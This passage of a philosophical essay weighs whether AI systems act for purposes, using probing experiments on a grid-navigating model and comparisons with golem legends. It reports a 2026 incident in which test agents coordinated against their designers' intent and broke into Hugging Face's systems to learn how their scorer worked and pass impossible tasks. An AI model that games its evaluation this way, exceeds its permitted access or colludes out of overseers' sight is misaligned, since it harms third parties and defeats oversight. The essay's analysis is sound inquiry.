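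The model chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. On open floors it never made a wrong move, but in mazes its accuracy fell to 66.6%. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, so the model wasn't simply favouring one direction. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

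Going for a key nobody asked for doesn't show that the model wanted it, since a shopping trolley with a bad wheel also pulls to one side without wanting anything there. A better test would be to put a wall in front of the useless key and see whether the model goes round it.

To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained a small network, called a probe, to predict what was in each square from the model's internal activity. It was right about 70% of the time. On average it placed both the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions, even on the largest grids, though it was much worse at finding walls. The researchers used a second kind of probe to look for plans. Just after the model finished reasoning, this probe predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. The best result for five moves in a row was only 7.3%,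 but random guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time.

If the model had a rough map, some of its wrong moves may have come from errors in that map. The researchers found that 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map they had decoded. This figure is hard to judge because two of the four directions often lead toward the goal, so many wrong moves would be right even on a random map. The model's moves also matched the real grid slightly more often (about 87%) than they matched the decoded map (82.5%). Arghal and colleagues suggest that this is because they had to reduce a blurred position to a single square.

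Even if the map is accurate, the model might not use it. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her hand, but the hand doesn't use that information. To test this, the researchers replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else. Replacing it in one layer of the network, at the points where they had read the map, had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they replaced it in all the layers at once, and only at certain points in the text. They say that they haven't yet established a causal link between the map and the moves. On Davidson's account, a belief is part of the reason for an action only if it helps cause the action. So even if the map counts as a belief, the experiment doesn't show that the model moved for a reason in his sense.

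### A motive for a break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing whether its agents could exploit software flaws when some of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 took part in the attack. Many had received tasks that a mistake in the test made impossible, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway.

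METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, also ascribes a motive, concluding that the main aim of the attack seems to have been to understand how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

This claim implies some predictions. If the agents had already known how the scorer worked, they would have had little reason to break in. If they had found a list of answers but nothing about the scorer, they would have kept looking. Someone who thinks they wanted the answers should expect the opposite in both cases. The claim therefore goes beyond reporting that a break-in happened, and a similar test could show that it is wrong.

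The explanation also depends on a false belief. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had reached their answers and to reject any reached in the wrong way. As METR understands it, OpenAI never included this check. Because the check didn't exist, something inside the agents has to represent it, as with the woman's search for the missing bucket. Dennett would call this representation a belief. Smithies would not if the agents feel nothing, but he could accept that it guided what they did.

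METR's evidence consists of more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote while reasoning. The investigators couldn't read it all, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. A small part of the activity is also missing from the data, and an agent's written reasoning may leave out what drove its actions. But the agents wrote that reasoning as they worked, which makes it better evidence than an explanation they gave afterwards.

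The motive also may not belong to every agent that took part. Some agents worked on tasks that others had assigned, and they could have done so without sharing the motive. The group could still have had it, just as the water company had reasons to buy the pump that none of its directors shared.

The agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had given them, though by means it had not approved. So the fact that OpenAI didn't want the attack doesn't show that the agents had a purpose of their own. Saying they had a motive also doesn't shift the blame onto them, since a company can be careless about what it lets a purposive system do.

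When one agent discovered the others, it wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". METR describes such messages as expressing great excitement. A model that learned to write from people would probably produce these words after such a discovery whether or not it felt anything, so they are weak evidence of excitement. The claim about motive doesn't depend on them, because an agent that found the others and calmly asked for help with the scorer would have had the same motive.

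The claim also leaves open whether the agents were free. Some of them recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. This counts in favour of free will on List's modest definition, because they seem to have represented a limit and gone past it, but it wouldn't satisfy Steward or Strawson. METR reports that the vast majority of the agents using the message board at the height of the attack took part. Most of the other 500 agents therefore probably weren't active on it at the time, and they shouldn't be counted as having refused.

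## How far the golem is a good comparison for AI

In the 1950s, Israelis were already using "golem" as an insult for computers. Even-Zohar recalls in *Golems* that an early Hebrew name for computers meant "electronic brain", and thinks people called them golems to point out that the machines had no brains. Writers now use the same comparison for machines that seem alarmingly clever.

### Wiener and Scholem

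In 1943, Norbert Wiener helped define purpose in terms of feedback. On the last page of *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), he calls the machine the modern counterpart of the golem of Prague, but the golem has a minuscule part in the book, as an essay in The New Atlantis points out. Wiener bases his main warning on other stories. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes on a dried paw for £200. Soon afterwards, a visitor from the factory where his son works tells him that his son has died in an accident, and offers him £200. The man gets the money he asked for, but he had taken for granted that his son would not be harmed.

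Wiener expected machines that learn to be literal-minded in the same way. Such a machine has a measure of success and changes its behaviour to score better, as a checkers program at IBM already did. Wiener wrote that if engineers set one to play a war game and defined success as victory, it would pursue victory even if this meant exterminating its own side, unless the definition also included survival. He suspected that the United States and Russia were considering using such machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons.

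People usually correct their wishes as they go, by comparing each result with what they expected. Wiener thought they would be unable to do this if the correction happened inside a machine that nobody could inspect until it finished. He said he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle for taking over. Fail-safe devices didn't reassure him much, because engineers can design them only for dangers they have already recognised.

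Wiener's stories illustrate at least three dangers, though he treats them as examples of one. The monkey's paw grants a badly worded wish. In Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a version of Lucian's story about the pestle, a broom keeps fetching water because the apprentice has forgotten the words that stop it. In a tale from the *Thousand and One Nights*, a fisherman frees a jinni who had decided, during centuries in a jar, to kill whoever let him out. Nobody ordered the jinni to do this, so more careful wording would not have helped the fisherman, who needed to know what the jinni wanted before opening the jar.

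In 1965, when the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot was about to dedicate a new computer, Gershom Scholem suggested calling it Golem Aleph, or "Golem Number One". The computer's designer agreed on condition that Scholem came and explained why. According to the National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot*, Scholem compared the computer with the golem of Prague. The golem came to life through the 22 letters of the Hebrew alphabet and ran on the name of God, while the computer ran on electricity and needed only 0 and 1, a simplification he thought the kabbalists would have welcomed. He also said the computer could learn to some extent, but doubted that the golem could correct its mistakes.

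In *What we can learn about AI from Jewish myth* (Washington Examiner), Michael Rosen quotes Scholem's warning that a golem may have "a dangerous tendency to outgrow" its maker's control. Scholem ended by asking the computer and its creator to develop peacefully and not destroy the world.

He was partly joking, and some of the likenesses are superficial, such as the need for energy, which every machine shares. His comparison between letters and code has lasted longest. Dauber (Sapir, 2023) describes the *Sefer Yetzirah* and its commentaries as a kind of programmer's manual. Capeller's *The Golem Allegories* (2017) had already called the likeness between kabbalah and software "a major cultural cliché".

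### Where the comparison holds

Golems and AI systems can both have more power than understanding. Weisel's golem can uproot trees, but nothing in the story suggests that it knows why people want them left standing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 could exploit flaws in the company's systems but were wrong about how their own test was scored. Their makers' understanding is limited too. A rabbi may know which letters to recite but not how they make clay walk, and engineers who know exactly how they trained a model often can't tell what its parameters represent.

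A maker's command can also differ from the maker's wish. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the New ‘Golem’?*, Baroff, a rabbi, uses the golem's literal obedience to explain the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what people actually want. He notes that in Yiddish *golem* came to mean an oaf who misses the context. The comparison fits the clay servant and Rosenberg's literal-minded golem better than Weisel's golem or the one in Chelm, because neither of those two causes trouble by taking an order too literally.

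Current language models also interpret instructions less literally than Wiener expected. A model told to fill a barrel will probably treat the rim as the limit, because it has learned from text in which people take this for granted. Wiener's warning applies better to training, where a program rewards any answer that meets the scoring rule as written, including answers the engineers would have rejected if they had thought of them.

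Baroff asks how we can be sure that our systems understand what we intend. But a system could understand our intentions perfectly and still do something else. Some of the agents in the July attack recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway, so explaining the task more clearly might not have stopped them.

AI is also like a golem in that it can be useful without having any standing. Hakham Tzvi ruled that a golem couldn't complete a prayer quorum, but he assumed it might be useful to its maker. A company can rely on an AI agent that has no rights and no vote. Wiener thought some people found this attractive for bad reasons. He described "gadget worshipers" who want a subordinate that works fast, never talks back and needs no consideration, which is close to what Weisel's narrator likes about golems. Wiener suspected they also want to shift responsibility for terrible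 decisions onto something else. He compared this to giving some members of a firing squad blank cartridges, so that none of them can be sure of having killed anyone.

Radanliev (2026) develops the point about responsibility in *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* by treating Talos, the golem and several real automata as models of delegation. He asks what authority people gave each one, how they could stop it, and where it failed. These are sensible questions about a booking agent too. But Radanliev also claims that artificial agents throughout history share features such as limited autonomy and a means of override, and that the ethical risk of AI comes from people giving up their responsibility rather than from machine autonomy.

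His examples can't establish this, because he chose each one to illustrate a point about delegation and left out others, such as Frankenstein's creature. The man with the knife in the Ben Sira legend had no delegated task. Stopping AI agents also differs from stopping a golem more than the comparison suggests. Rabbi Loew could stop his one golem by pulling a name out of its mouth, whereas OpenAI had to stop hundreds of agents that were in touch with one another.

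### What an answer would have told Zeira

Rava's man could be identified as artificial because he did not speak, but current AI systems talk fluently. Some Jewish writers thought no human could make a creature that speaks. Sefaria's *What is a Golem?* includes a passage from Rabbi Naftali Zvi Herz's prayer book of 1560. Herz says that people can create a creature with the *Sefer Yetzirah* but only God can give it speech, which he links with intelligence. Engineers have now done what Herz reserved for God if "speech" means giving sensible answers, but if it means having a speaking soul, sensible answers no longer show that the speaker has one.

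If Rava's man had answered, Zeira could not have told from the answer whether a colleague had made him. The man with the knife argues eloquently, yet he is also a made being. So a fluent answer might have fooled Zeira, and whether it should have satisfied him depends on why speech mattered.

Perhaps speech was only a sign of the soul, as the Maharsha thought. If so, it was a good sign as long as nothing without a soul could talk. A language model learned to write from people, so its fluency is much weaker evidence that it has a mind than that those people did. To test a language model, Zeira would need a different sign, and the Talmud doesn't record what else he would have accepted.

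Speech might instead have mattered because it lets a speaker do things such as give reasons, make promises and answer for them. On this view, a machine that reliably did all this would have a stronger claim, whatever it was made of. Goodman, in *Alchemy, Mythology, and Artificial Intelligence*, objects to this kind of standard. He says that accepting Turing's idea that a machine might pass for human means defining humanity in purely functional terms, "as if we humans were input-output mechanisms." But one can treat conversation as evidence of a mind without claiming that a mind is nothing more, just as a doctor can treat a high temperature as evidence of an infection.

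John Searle questioned whether even conversation is evidence of understanding, using a thought experiment that Drob applies to artificial people in *How to Create a Golem*. A man who knows no Chinese sits alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the ones the rules prescribe, and passes them back. His answers are perfect, but he doesn't understand them. Searle concluded that a computer, which also handles symbols by rules, doesn't understand them either.

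A common reply is that the man is only one part of a larger system, and nobody expects a single brain cell to understand Chinese. Searle's conclusion therefore doesn't follow from the man's ignorance alone. But the reply doesn't show that the whole system understands Chinese, so Zeira would still have had reason to be cautious.

Drob thinks a digital golem that did everything a person does would still not be a person if it had no feelings or other experiences. He compares it to a stage set of a forest, which may look convincing although the trees are plastic. The comparison is reasonable for judging whether something is a person, but less helpful for judging whether it acts for a purpose, because a plastic tree can do some of what a real tree does, such as give shade.

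Purpose doesn't require speech. If Rava's man found his own way to Zeira's house, he was acting purposefully before anyone spoke to him. But speech would have made his purpose easier to investigate. Zeira could have asked him where he was going next, and watched whether he went there and what he did if the road was closed. If his movements matched his words, that would have been better evidence of purpose than fluent talk alone. METR could use the written reasoning of the Hugging Face attackers in this way, whereas nobody can question a mute golem about its plans.

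### Aims that nobody spoke

The obedient golem gets its task from one person, who says it aloud, and its mind may come from the same person. Lilla's *Ignorance and Bliss* retells the version of the legend that Scholem told at Rehovot, in which Rabbi Loew gives the clay figure the power of his own mind, which came ultimately from God. A language model, by contrast, learns from the writing of a vast number of people who wanted different things. Engineers choose that writing and the rewards for later training, but they don't put the resulting dispositions into the model one by one.

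Wiener partly anticipated the problem this creates when he warned that a goal-seeking machine "will not necessarily seek our goals unless we design it for that purpose." But he assumed that a machine trained to win would try to win. Training can instead lead a system to seek something that merely tended to accompany success, which may be why OpenAI's open model sometimes went for a useless key in the grid experiment.

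That habit may not be an aim, but an aim could arise in the same way. The mistake also differs from that of the monkey's paw. A literal-minded servant told to reach the goal would have ignored the key, and the researchers could not have prevented the detour just by noticing an ambiguity in their instructions.

Some golems have aims that nobody gave them. Leivick's golem wants company, and the man with the knife wants to stop people from abandoning God. So this difference counts against comparing AI to the obedient servant, but not against every comparison with a golem. However, neither author explains how the being came to want these things, which an engineer would need to know.

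Rosen adds two other creatures from Jewish tradition. A *dybbuk* is a spirit that possesses someone and amplifies a bad trait, and a *maggid* is a friendly spirit that inspires scholars. Someone who drafts letters with a chatbot may well be more like a scholar with a *maggid* than a rabbi with a golem, because the ideas and purposes are still partly the writer's own. But we have to know how independently the system works before we can choose the right creature, so we can't use the comparison to find that out.

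### What a legend can prove

An article in Jewish Vues complains that much Jewish discussion of AI starts with the golem's status in religious law and often goes no further. It acknowledges that the comparison may seem strained, since a golem is a physical thing made by mystical means and AI is code, but still treats the golem as an "incomplete" analogy that helps people ask the right questions.

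The difference in materials isn't a strong objection when the subject is purpose, because most accounts of purpose apply equally to clay and code. The complaint about ending with the golem is more serious. Suppose someone argues:

1. Golems carry out tasks and have no inner life.
2. AI systems carry out tasks.
3. So AI systems probably have no inner life.

An argument like this can have some force when it is about animals, because biologists can check whether two features occur together. The first premise about golems could be true only if storytellers had made it so, and hardly any of them did. Finding more similarities between golems and computers wouldn't strengthen the argument, since nobody has observed which features of golems occur together.

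A story is more useful against a claim about what words mean. Weisel's golem sweeps the street but never speaks, and readers follow the story without finding a contradiction, so acting for a purpose probably doesn't mean being able to say what the purpose is. We can also change one detail, such as by giving the golem a voice or a fear of water, and see whether our judgement changes. Radanliev makes a similar point when he calls myths "culturally encoded thought experiments" and describes his comparison as thematic rather than empirical.

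The comparison doesn't require golems to exist, so it doesn't show that anyone could make one. An author can give a golem any combination of abilities that readers will accept, but an engineer may find that one ability depends on another.

The legends don't settle what we should do, either. In *Golems Among Us* (2004), Rabbi Byron Sherwin draws on the golem to support most biotechnology and to oppose merging people with machines. The New Atlantis finds it unclear whether he gets his conclusions from the legend or reads them into it. It also notes that the Talmud's phrase about being God's partner in creation, central to his case for human creativity, refers in context to a judge who gives a true verdict. Rosen uses the same tradition to argue for voluntary guidelines and a kill switch. Someone who wanted to ban artificial people could cite Zeira, who sent Rava's man back to dust before the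 man had done any harm.

In defending an analogy between living things and machines that reproduce, Wiener said he thought it as dangerous to reject an analogy without proof as to assert one on insufficient evidence. To show that such machines were possible, he described the electrical components that would let one machine copy another's behaviour, rather than relying on a legend. Other engineers could therefore check whether the method would work.
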